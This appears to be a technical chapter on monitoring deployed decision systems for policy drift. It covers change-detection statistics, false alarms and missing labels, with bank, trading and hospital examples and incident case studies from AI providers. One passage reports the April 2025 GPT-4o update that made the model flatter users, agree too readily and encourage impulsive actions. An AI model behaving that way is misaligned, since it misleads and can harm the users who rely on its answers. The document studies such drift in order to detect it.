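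An average delay can also conceal a few very slow detections. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, instead bound the *latency*, a delay that the detector exceeds with probability at most δ_D. For a generalised likelihood ratio test with a known normal distribution and an unknown new mean, their bound is

(2σ²/Δ²) × (√β + √ln(2/δ_D))²

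where Δ is the change in the mean, σ measures the noise and β is the trigger level. Take a horizon of 10,000 steps and allow a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a late one. Then β is about 37, and the bound is 141 steps for a rise of one standard deviation and 561 for half of one. For a rise of 0.1 it is about 14,000 steps, longer than the horizon, so the guarantee is empty. Actual latencies may be shorter than these bounds.

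### The trading and fraud monitors over 810 trials

Aldridge and Krawciw tested their trading and fraud monitors on a grid of three window lengths (10, 20 and 30), three drift strengths (0.8, 1.2 and 1.6) and three multipliers k for the trigger level (3, 4 and 5). They ran each of the 27 combinations with 30 random seeds, for a total of 810 trials per domain. They counted a drift as detected if an alarm came within 200 steps or batches after it.

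The replay monitor detected every trading drift, and the passive monitor detected 99.9% of them. The fraud monitor detected 79%. With a window of 20 and a drift strength of 1.2, the results were:

| k | Trading, replay: mean delay | Share in alarm | Fraud: detected | Mean delay | Share in alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 steps | 2.33% | 100% | 18 batches | 0.43% |
| 4 | 5.5 steps | 0.97% | 100% | 35 batches | 0 |
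| 5 | 8.3 steps | 0.27% | 80% | 83 batches | 0 |

The average delay of 83 batches excludes the fifth of runs with no alarm. Assigning each of those runs a delay of 200 batches, the minimum possible, raises the average to 106.

The overall detection rate of 79% depends on which drifts the grid contains. The fraud monitor detected almost all drifts of strength 1.6, 89% of those of strength 1.2 and 47% of those of strength 0.8. A grid with more weak drifts would have produced a lower overall rate.

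The 810 trials also provide less evidence than 810 independent trials would. The trading monitor's false-alarm share is 0.97% at all three drift strengths, identical to the last published digit, so the combinations probably reuse the same 30 random streams. Even with 30 detections out of 30, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

Across the grid, replay detected drift about three times faster than the passive monitor. Its advantage was much larger in the single published run, where replay took 7 steps and the passive monitor took 55.

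### How many detections came by chance

At k = 4, the replay monitor's share of 0.97% is about 300 times what a normal distribution would give, because of the long upper tail and the estimation error described earlier. The ratio is about 17 at k = 3 and more than 9,000 at k = 5, so an operator who wants very rare false alarms can't use a normal table to set the limit.

False alarms can be counted as detections, because any alarm in the 200 steps after the drift counts. If a false alarm lasts five steps on average, a share of 0.97% means one new false alarm every 515 steps, and an unchanged policy would raise at least one within 200 steps about 32% of the time. If alarms last ten steps, the figure is 18%. (Treating the steps as independent would give 86%, which is far too high for 20-step windows.) The true figure may be lower still, because a few runs with badly estimated limits probably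 produce most of the false alarms.

The delays show that chance explains very few of the trading detections. Chance alarms within the 200 steps would come after about 94 steps on average, but the replay monitor's alarms came after 5.5. Under the five-step assumption, an unchanged policy would have raised an alarm by then in only about 2% of runs.

For the fraud monitor, the same assumption gives a 16% chance of a false alarm within 200 batches at k = 3. The monitor detected 83% of the weakest drifts, with a mean delay of 65 batches. If false alarms are independent of real detections, excluding them lowers the detection rate to about 80%.

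### Choosing between false alarms and delay

Aldridge and Krawciw set k = 3 for fraud because detecting this drift late could expose the bank to liability for discrimination, which they consider worse than a few extra reviews. For trading they set k = 4, since a false alarm leads to an expensive review and a late alarm carries no comparable legal risk.

The grid also supports both choices. Lowering k from 4 to 3 shortens the fraud monitor's delay by 17 batches and puts it in alarm 0.43% of the time. The same change shortens the trading monitor's delay by 1.2 steps and adds 1.36 percentage points to its time in alarm, so the trading desk would get more false alarms for a much smaller gain.

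The delay in detecting the fraud drift also leads to wrongful declines. Each batch contains about 290 legitimate payments from the affected segment, and the drift raises their decline rate by 14 percentage points. This adds about 41 wrongful declines per batch, or about 700 over the 17 batches by which k = 3 shortens the delay. Whether avoiding these declines justifies the additional reviews depends on how often such drifts happen, which the simulation does not address.

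### Measuring blind spots with injected changes

An institution can measure how its own monitor responds to different changes by introducing them deliberately:

1. Take a copy of the policy and validated inputs that played no part in calibration.
2. Choose several types of change, such as a stronger reaction to cost, a shift of declines between customer groups, a change in one rare context and a slow trend.
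3. Give each type several sizes, including zero.
4. Start the change at random times, run the monitor as in normal use, and repeat on different stretches of data.
5. For each type and size, record the share of runs with an alarm between the change and the deadline. Runs without one count as misses.

The runs with a change of size zero show how often chance alone produces a "detection". The others show how large a change must be before the monitor reliably detects it. The fraud grid provides such a curve for one type of change, here with a window of 20 batches:

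| Drift strength | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83% | 43% | 13% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a strength of 0.8, the filter's estimated odds of fraud are about 2.2 times as high for a customer in the affected segment as for an otherwise identical customer outside it. A compliance officer would probably want to know about a difference this large, but at k = 5 the monitor misses it in seven cases out of eight.

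If a monitor detects all n changes injected in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs with no misses.

A bank without a working copy of its filter can alter the log instead, for example by turning some approvals into declines. This tests whether the statistic responds, but the altered log doesn't show how people would have reacted. Declined customers might have tried again or left, and thieves might have changed their methods.

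The test covers only the types of change its designers thought of. Aldridge and Krawciw inject one type per domain, always as an abrupt step at the same time, and they acknowledge that the grid omits gradual drift, intermittent drift and changes in the noise. A monitor could detect every injected change and still miss two simultaneous changes that cancel out. An independent team can reduce this risk by designing changes without knowing which statistic the monitor uses.

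Sample size alone also sets a limit, which an institution can calculate before any simulation. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, do this for audits of clinical risk models, which compare error rates between groups of patients. The smallest difference that an audit can reliably detect is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is a reference rate, which they set to 0.3, and n is the number of patients with the condition in the smallest group. The constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. In their synthetic data, error rates differed by 0.11 between age groups, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest group had only about 30 patients with the condition, so the audit could reliably detect only differences above 0.33. Twelve of the 15 ways they grouped patients had this problem.

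The same formula applies to the fraud filter. A bank that compares two samples of 300 legitimate payments, with decline rates near 11%, can reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more.

### Average delays that leave out the misses

Roy and colleagues also tested a CUSUM monitor on the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those on Medicaid or without insurance. Each run had 40 steps, and each step was a window of 1,200 patients. Halfway through, they made the model miss more cases among the Medicaid and uninsured patients. They simulated three patient cohorts for each of the 16 diseases, giving 48 runs, and tried three trigger levels, set at multiples of the normal standard deviation.

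| Trigger level | Detected | Mean delay when detected | Mean delay, misses counted as 20 windows | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 4.2 windows | 59 | 11 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 5.4 windows | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 6.4 windows | 11 | 3 |

Roy and colleagues point out that the usual average delay leaves out missed changes, so a strict trigger looks better than it is. The fourth column is a rough correction that uses the 20 or so windows left in each run. This correction more than doubles every delay. The true delays of the missed runs could be much longer.

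The reported average run lengths for the three trigger levels are 10, 21 and 52 windows. Each is the 576 monitored windows before the change divided by the number of false alarms, so it measures how often alarms occur across all runs. Most runs go longer before their first alarm because the alarms cluster. At the middle trigger level, 43 of the 48 runs had no false alarm in 12 windows, which would suggest a mean time to the first alarm of about 109 windows if every run had the same constant risk.

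The risk of each error varied by cohort. At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. That second cohort had the noisiest baseline, so the monitor gave it the highest trigger level. Roy and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent tradeoff between false alarms and misses comes from differences between cohorts. Three cohorts are too few to show how common such differences are, but an average over hospitals or customer populations may describe none of them. An institution should therefore calibrate and test the monitor on data from the population where it will be used.

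### Delays no better than chance

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which a short detection delay is misleading. Two simulated agents learn to cooperate. One sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, which the other uses to find the goal. After 20,000 of 40,000 training episodes, either the rule for rewards or the colours of the landmarks change. Both are environment shifts, but delays and false alarms can be compared in the same way for policy drift.

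All three detectors use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare recent values with earlier ones. One applies it to the raw reward per episode, another to a moving average of the rewards, and the third to a measure of how sharply that average is changing. The paper proposes the third, called PPR. Each figure below is an average over three runs unless the table lists fewer.

| Values tested | Delay, new reward rule | Delay, new colours | Alarms before the change |
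|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 18,424 episodes (1 of 3 runs) | 4,178 episodes (1 of 3 runs) | 0 to 0.3 |
| Moving average | 104 episodes | 52 episodes | about 300 |
| PPR | 251 episodes | 262 episodes | 8 to 11 |

Delays of 52 and 104 episodes make the moving average seem fastest, but they provide no evidence that it detected the change. It raised 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, so someone who started watching at a random time would wait about 67 episodes for the next alarm. PPR raised an alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes before the change. If its alarms came at random, three runs would average a delay of 250 episodes or less under 1% of the time, so PPR probably did respond to the changes.

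That conclusion rests on three runs per scenario. PPR is also sensitive to its settings. It detected none of the colour changes when one smoothing parameter was raised from 0.67 to 1, and it raised 44 alarms before the change when the parameter was 0.5. The final value was a compromise, and the alternatives were tested on the same three colour-change runs that appear in the paper's main results, so PPR may perform worse on new runs.

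### When a missed change hides the next one

A missed change can make later changes harder to detect if the monitor keeps updating its reference data. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning under Multiple Change Points*, call this *endogenous confounding*. Suppose a statistic averages 0 for 200 steps and then 0.3 for another 200, and the monitor misses the rise. Its reference average is now 0.15. If the statistic then returns to 0, it has fallen by 0.3 but is only 0.15 below the reference. The information rate is proportional to the square of the difference, so the monitor gets a quarter of the evidence per step that it would get with a reference of 0.3.

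Gafni and colleagues argue against trying to detect every change. They study an algorithm that estimates a changing average, and they measure its performance by adding up the squared error at each step. An undetected shift of 0.1 that lasts 50 steps adds 0.1² × 50 = 0.5 to the total, while a false alarm makes the algorithm discard useful data. Their detector ignores small or brief shifts and restarts its estimate after larger ones. They prove that its total error is close to the lowest achievable in the worst case.

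This argument depends on the harm growing with the square of the change. In a fraud filter, a small change in a statistic can mean serious harm for a few customers, as in the example of drift between customer groups. An institution has to consider the consequences of changes, not just their size in standard deviations, when deciding which ones it can accept missing.

### Many monitors and few real changes

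Institutions usually run more than one monitor. If 50 independent monitors each have an average run length of 1,000 steps, together they raise a false alarm about every 20 steps. Restoring the combined average to 1,000 steps requires higher trigger levels, as in the earlier search over contexts. A rise of one standard deviation then takes about 22 steps to detect instead of 14.

If all 50 monitors computed the same number, no correction would be necessary. Real monitors fall between this extreme and full independence. Song discusses the same issue for analysts who search over many statistics. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of statistics, is always valid but can be stricter than necessary when the statistics are correlated. Rerunning the complete search on resampled normal data gives a limit that accounts for their dependence. The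 correction must also include settings that the analyst tried and rejected, if the analyst used the same data to make that choice.

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when real changes are rare. Let r be the number of harmful changes per step, d the probability of detecting one, and A the average run length. The share of alarms that are real is about

rd/(rd + 1/A)

If the fraud monitor runs at k = 3 and a false alarm is again assumed to last five batches, a new false alarm starts about every 1,160 batches, or about every six days at a bank that processes 200 batches a day. If the bank retrains its filter monthly and one retrain in ten causes harmful drift, a real change occurs about every 300 days. Even if the monitor detects every real change, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

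Raising k to 4 would reduce false alarms, but the grid cannot show by how much. At that setting, the monitor raised no false alarms in 3,000 hold-out batches, but those batches cover only 15 days of data for this bank, so the true rate could still be one false alarm every five days.

Using the retraining dates makes a bigger difference. In the 200 batches after a retrain, the chance of a harmful drift is 10% and the chance of a false alarm is about 16%. An alarm during that day is real about 41% of the time:

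0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16) ≈ 0.41

The bank could therefore immediately investigate any alarm that follows a retrain, and otherwise ask for more evidence first, such as a replay or a second batch of data. It would still need some monitoring on ordinary days, because it wouldn't know when a vendor had made a silent update.

### Changes that the monitor should ignore

Some alarms correctly report a change that nobody needs to act on, such as a seasonal shift in customers. *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies how to detect a harmful change while ignoring a harmless one. It assumes that the operator knows the distribution of normal data (f₀), of data after the harmful change (f_B) and of data after the harmless change (f_C).

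A CUSUM that compares f_B with f₀ may raise an alarm for the harmless change, because its total rises on average whenever the data are closer to f_B than to f₀. Comparing f_B with f_C instead avoids this, but the total may then rise during normal operation if normal data are closer to f_B than to f_C.

Both problems occur when the harmful change lies between normal behaviour and the harmless change. Suppose the bank's decline rate is normally 10%, rises to 20% in December because customers shop differently, and would rise to 15% after a bad retrain. The CUSUM that tests for 15% against 10% gains 0.035 per payment on average in December, and the one that tests for 15% against 20% gains 0.026 per payment on average on ordinary days. Raising an alarm only when both totals are high doesn't solve the problem, because the second may already be far above its limit when December starts.

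Chen and colleagues propose two solutions. One starts the second CUSUM only after the first has passed its limit. The other runs both together and resets the second to zero whenever the first falls to zero, which usually shortens the delay. If the average run length must be at least γ both in normal operation and after a harmless change, the best possible delay when γ is large is about

ln γ/min[D(f_B ‖ f₀), D(f_B ‖ f_C)]

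For the bank, with γ equal to one million, detecting the bad retrain takes about 1,130 payments if the monitor may also raise alarms in December, and about 1,650 if it must ignore December. Running one CUSUM after the other takes up to about 2,780. The analysis covers one change of either type, so it does not apply to a bad retrain in mid-December.

The delay grows without limit as the harmful change becomes more like the harmless one. In the earlier example, a shift in shopping habits and a policy drift both raise the decline rate from 10% to 15%. D(f_B ‖ f_C) is then zero, so no rule based on that rate alone can detect one and ignore the other.

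## Changes hidden by the environment, missing outcomes or untracked behaviour

An environment shift can hide policy drift as well as imitate it. If the two happen together, their effects on the monitored statistic may cancel, leaving it unchanged.

### Calm markets can hide a drifted policy

As long as the position limit rarely binds, the regret of the trading policy of Aldridge and Krawciw is

½ × θ × Var(c)

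where θ is the strength of the reaction to cost and Var(c) is the variance of costs. A monitor that follows regret therefore tracks a product of one number that belongs to the policy and one that belongs to the market.

| | Reaction θ | Cost variance | Regret | Covariance ÷ cost variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated period | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Drift in a calm market | 1.2 | 1/6 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
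| No drift, volatile market | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

In the middle row, the policy has become six times as reactive, but regret is the same as in the validated period. Replaying the policy on the costs that actually occurred doesn't reveal the change either, because the replay statistic has the same distribution as before. But when costs return to their usual variance, regret rises to 0.53, and the desk gets its first alarm only once the policy is already overreacting to a more volatile market.

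In the bottom row, the policy is unchanged, but a 58% rise in the standard deviation of costs is enough to raise regret to the replay monitor's trigger level of 0.251.

Dividing the covariance by the cost variance removes both faults, as the last column shows (with the sign reversed to make it positive). The result is the slope of a line fitted to trades against costs, which estimates θ directly. The table does not account for the position limit, which binds in at most about 3% of periods in these three rows.

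The slope is harder to estimate when costs barely move. With a 20-step window, its standard error is about 0.12 in the validated market and 0.30 in the calm one. A limit four standard errors above 0.2 would be 0.68 in the validated market. If the desk kept that limit in the calm market, about 1 window in 20 would exceed it with no drift. Adjusting the limit for the larger error would raise it to about 1.4, above the drifted slope of 1.2. A 60-step window lowers the adjusted limit to about 0.85. Some extra delay is unavoidable because the calm market reduces the information rate of the drift from about 2 to 0.33 per step, before allowing for the position limit.

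The slope also understates θ when many trades hit the position limit. With normally distributed inputs, it equals θ times the share of trades inside the limit. After the published drift, a quarter of trades are at the limit and the slope is 0.90 instead of 1.2, which is still far from 0.2. But if costs became 35 times as variable, only a sixth of the drifted policy's trades would stay inside the limit, and the slope would return to 0.2. To catch this, the desk can also track the share of trades at the limit. With replay access, it can instead run the policy at the same fixed costs every day, such as one unit above and one unit below average, so that the market doesn't affect the result.

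### Separating a change in inputs from a change in response

The slope works because the desk knows that cost is the relevant input and the response is roughly linear. *What Changed?*, from September 2026, offers a more general method. It compares a reference window of data with a recent one by training two classifiers to predict which window each case came from, one using only the inputs and the other using the inputs and the output. If the inputs alone predict the window better than chance, the inputs have changed. If adding the output improves the prediction, the relation between inputs and outputs has changed.

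In terms of information, with Z for the window, X for the inputs and Y for the output, the method estimates the two terms of

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The second term is zero whenever the response to each input is unchanged, however far the inputs have moved. Applied to the bank's payments, with the filter's decision as the output, the exact values are:

| | Share of payments to new merchants | Declined, new merchants | Overall decline rate | Input term | Response term |
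|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment shift | 40% | 30% | 15% | 0.024 | 0 |
| Policy drift | 20% | 55% | 15% | 0 | 0.0065 |
| Both, offsetting | 10% | 55% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.0044 |

In the last row, customers make half as many payments to new merchants as in the validated period. This exactly offsets the filter's higher decline rate for those payments, so the overall decline rate is still 10%, even though both terms are above zero.

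The two terms add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely windows. When the inputs barely overlap, the input term is close to this maximum, so the response term must be small whether or not the policy changed. The monitor therefore reports "incomparable" once the input term passes 90% of the maximum. A bank that moved its filter to a new country might get this result, and would need new validation data before concluding anything about drift.

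The paper tests the monitor on four kinds of synthetic stream, with ten runs of each. In two kinds the relation between inputs and labels changes, in one only the inputs change, and in one nothing changes. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 40 runs, detected all 30 changes and identified each type correctly. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 9%. It took the monitor 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. A detector that uses only inputs found the input change after 1,000 cases but missed every change in the relation. Detectors that track a model's errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which would have prompted unnecessary retraining.

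After the input change, retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. After one of the changes in the relation, retraining raised it from 0.604 to 0.862. Identifying the type of change can therefore prevent a lot of unnecessary labelling and retraining.

Slow detection is the main weakness. A re-implementation of WATCH, the reweighting monitor of Prinster and colleagues, detected the sharpest changes within 34 to 51 cases but missed three of five subtler ones. The synthetic changes are also tidier than real ones. On INSECTS, a real data set with five documented changes, the monitor detected the inputs and the relation changing together every time. It is designed to report such cases as a change in the relation, so that report does not rule out an environment shift as well.

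The paper uses correct labels as the output. If the log records every input that affects the system's actions, a policy drift monitor can instead use those actions, which are available immediately.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

Labels are still needed to judge whether decisions are right, but sometimes a decision changes the label. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study this problem in hospitals. One of their examples is a system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts lead clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk, clinicians treat all of them, and treatment halves the risk. About 20 patients then go into shock instead of 40, so the correct predictions look twice as high as they should be.

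The obvious remedy is to judge the predictions only on patients who received standard care. But clinicians decide who those patients are, and their habits change as they come to trust the system. Take 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 10% and 1,000 with a predicted risk of 40%, and assume that the predictions are right and that clinicians treat only high-risk patients:

| Share of high-risk patients treated | Untreated patients | Events among them | Event rate |
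|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 420 | 23% |
| 80% | 1,200 | 180 | 15% |

The event rate falls by a third although neither the patients nor the predictions have changed. A monitor that tracks overall accuracy among untreated patients can make the same mistake. But within each level of predicted risk, the untreated patients' event rate stays the same, at 10% or 40%. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor outcomes given the prediction, and they prove that this gives a valid test under either of two assumptions.

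One assumption is *conditional exchangeability*. Among patients with the same prediction and other recorded characteristics, who gets treated must be unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. This fails if clinicians choose the patients who look sickest, based on signs that nobody records.

The alternative, *time-constant selection bias*, allows for such choices as long as their effect is stable. Suppose that patients with a predicted risk of 40% have a 40% risk on average, but the untreated ones have a 30% risk because clinicians treat the sickest. If the true risk rises to 50% and the gap stays at 10 points, the untreated patients' rate rises from 30% to 40%, which is too low but shows the correct increase. The monitor must measure changes as differences in probability, because a constant gap in probability is not constant on other scales, such as log odds.

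Both cases also require that earlier outcomes do not influence later data in ways the monitor does not account for. If the hospital keeps retraining the model, it has to use separate patients for retraining and monitoring.

Their detector is a form of CUSUM. In its simplest version, it sums the differences between outcomes and predicted risks over every possible stretch of recent patients and takes the largest absolute total. To set the limit, it repeatedly simulates outcomes for the patients who actually arrived, assuming nothing has changed. A shift towards low-risk patients therefore changes the limit as well as the total.

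A valid test can still be slow to detect a change. In one simulation, clinicians over-trusted the predictions and treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%. This substantially delayed detection when the predictions deteriorated mostly for high-risk patients, because few of the affected patients remained untreated. It made little difference when the predictions deteriorated equally at both ends of the risk scale. In another simulation, clinicians began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the predictions deteriorated, and detection power fell by 30%.

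The team also applied the detector to records of 2,434 surgical patients from the University of California, San Francisco. A model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the researchers counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. They trained the model on data up to May 2019, then left it unchanged and started monitoring in mid-December. The detector raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May of that year. The researchers list three possible causes: new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health. When they retrained the model after every ten patients, the detector found no change.

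This is an environment shift, since the original model stayed fixed. The application shows that the method can run on hospital data, but it is weaker evidence that the method handles feedback, because the hospital had not deployed the model and its predictions could not have influenced treatment. The researchers also assumed conditional exchangeability and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. The untreated group could include patients who had received one drug, so a change in how doctors gave that drug might have changed their outcomes.

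### Declined payments and late chargebacks

Missing outcomes are a worse problem for a fraud filter with a fixed cutoff. Clinicians leave some high-risk patients untreated, which shows what happens without treatment, but the filter declines every payment above its cutoff, so outcomes are available only for approved payments. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. It is closely related to *verification bias* in medicine, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis in only some patients.

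Missing labels can make harmful drift look like an improvement. Suppose an update declines 1,000 more payments, of which 10 are fraudulent. Under the bank's cost table, the update prevents 10 units of fraud and adds 990 × 0.1 = 99 units of harm to customers, but the bank's records show only the 10 units saved.

Reweighting approved payments cannot fill this gap, because none of them are above the cutoff. The bank has to approve a small random share of the payments that the filter would decline. With 200,000 payments a day and a decline rate of 12.5%, a 2% share is 500 payments a day. In the simulated fraud data, about 70 of these would be fraudulent, at a cost of 70 units, and approving the other 430 would avoid 43 units of customer harm. The net cost of 27 units is about 0.4% of the roughly 6,700 units that the filter's mistakes already cost each day.

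Each sampled payment represents 50 declined ones. The sample would include about 130 legitimate payments from the affected customer segment on a normal day, and about 290 after the retrain. The segment's decline rate would reveal the change sooner, but the sample would also show that most of the extra declines were mistakes. A bank could make the sample cheaper by leaving out very large payments, but it would then learn nothing about declines of those payments.

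Even for approved payments, the labels arrive late. *What Changed?* measures how this affects detection. With immediate labels, its monitor detected a change in the relation after 1,300 cases. Delaying the labels by 1,000 and 2,000 cases delayed detection by the same amounts, to 2,300 and 3,300 cases. The label delay did not affect detection of input changes.

Late labels can make the bank wait far longer than the detector's own delay. The fraud monitor needs 13 batches after the retrain to detect the change, or about an hour and a half at 200 batches a day. If labels take four weeks to arrive, another 5,600 batches pass first. At about 41 extra wrongful declines per batch, the total rises from about 530 to roughly 230,000. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest covering the gap by monitoring the model's internal confidence, which needs no labels, but they do not test whether it responds to this kind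 of drift.

Incomplete labels can also bias the monitor's results. If it counts a payment as legitimate until a chargeback arrives, last week's payments will look safer than last month's even when the fraud rate hasn't changed. The bank can avoid this by comparing payments at the same age, for example by counting only chargebacks that arrived within three weeks of purchase, both for this month's payments and for the validated ones. That comparison fails if customers start reporting fraud faster, so the bank should record the date of each chargeback as well as the date of the payment.

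### A model that users liked too much

Sometimes the relevant data exist, but nobody has turned them into a statistic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

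The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

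Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. An alarm triggered by falling approval would not have helped, because people often approve of flattery.

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April without announcing it prominently, because it expected the effects to be subtle. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about a day. A customer who calibrated a monitor during that week would have collected data from three different policies.

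OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to improve its evaluations and user trials, and to add an optional early testing phase for some releases.

### Faults that affected some requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a different kind of failure. Its Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025 because of three faults in the systems that served them:

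- From 5 August, the service sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones.
- From 25 August, a configuration error on one type of hardware occasionally made unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token.

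The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

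Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the routing error was hard to find. Suppose 80% of answers normally pass a quality check, but only 60% pass when the request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and it takes about 560,000 checked answers for that fall to equal three standard errors. If 16% are misrouted, about 1,400 are enough. If the log records which type of server handled each request, 36 answers from the wrong server are enough, and about 4,500 requests would produce that many even at the 0.8% rate.

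Anthropic fixed the two token faults with rollbacks between 2 and 12 September. The routing fix reached Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September. The company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, and it developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions. It also added a pre-deployment test for unexpected characters.

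### Similar cases in 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. A bug then deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, making it forgetful and repetitive. Finally, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of the agent's messages.

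Internal tests had detected the effect of less reasoning, and Anthropic had judged the slight loss of quality acceptable, but users disagreed. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. The line in the prompt passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

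OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower change. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors, without the sudden drop in an evaluation that usually points to a fault. According to *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*, a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in an analysis of the model's verbal habits, which showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52%.

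The Deep Feed (2026) reports that, by the time of GPT-5.4, a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent under this setting as elsewhere. The personality's reward signal had favoured creature metaphors, and the habit then spread through later training data.

A monitor could have found this without anyone suggesting the word. Suppose "goblin" originally appeared in 1 answer in 10,000. A rise of 175% has an information rate of about 0.0001 per answer, so at an average run length of one million answers, the delay formula gives a detection delay of about 134,000 answers. Searching 100,000 words raises the delay to about 245,000 answers, which is still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Sorting the alarms would be harder, since a popular film about goblins would trigger the same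 alarm. Sending the same prompts to the old and new versions would rule out that explanation.

### Drift, serving faults and the missing data

These accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. They also cover only cases that somebody noticed. Still, they are detailed enough to separate changes in the policy from faults in serving it, and to work out which data would have revealed each one.

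| Change | In force | Kind | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24–29 April 2025 | Policy drift through training | Old and new answers to prompts where agreeing with the user is wrong |
| Claude requests reach the wrong servers | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Serving fault | Quality scores with the server type recorded |
| Claude selects the wrong tokens | 25 August to 12 September 2025 | Serving faults | Token probabilities for the same prompts on each type of hardware |
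| Claude Code reasons less | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Policy drift through a setting | Task results and user choices at each reasoning level |
| Claude Code loses earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Serving fault | The full context sent to the model, with the session's idle time |
| Claude Code limits message length | 16–20 April 2026 | Policy drift through the system prompt | Broad coding tests with and without the new line |
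| OpenAI models mention goblins | From November 2025 | Policy drift through training | Word counts by personality setting on fixed prompts |

The distinction matters most to the provider, who has to decide whether to restore an old model or repair a server. For a bank that validated the whole service, both kinds of change alter the policy, and probes sent through the live service could detect either if they covered the affected requests.

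Behaviour that nobody has thought to measure needs a more open-ended comparison. OpenAI's testers had already noticed something odd about GPT-4o, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the numbers. A blind comparison could turn such impressions into a statistic. A tester reads the old and new versions' answers to the same prompt, in random order, and guesses which is new. If the tester is right 70% of the time, about 36 pairs are enough on average for the evidence to favour a real difference by 20 to 1. The tester can then describe what changed.
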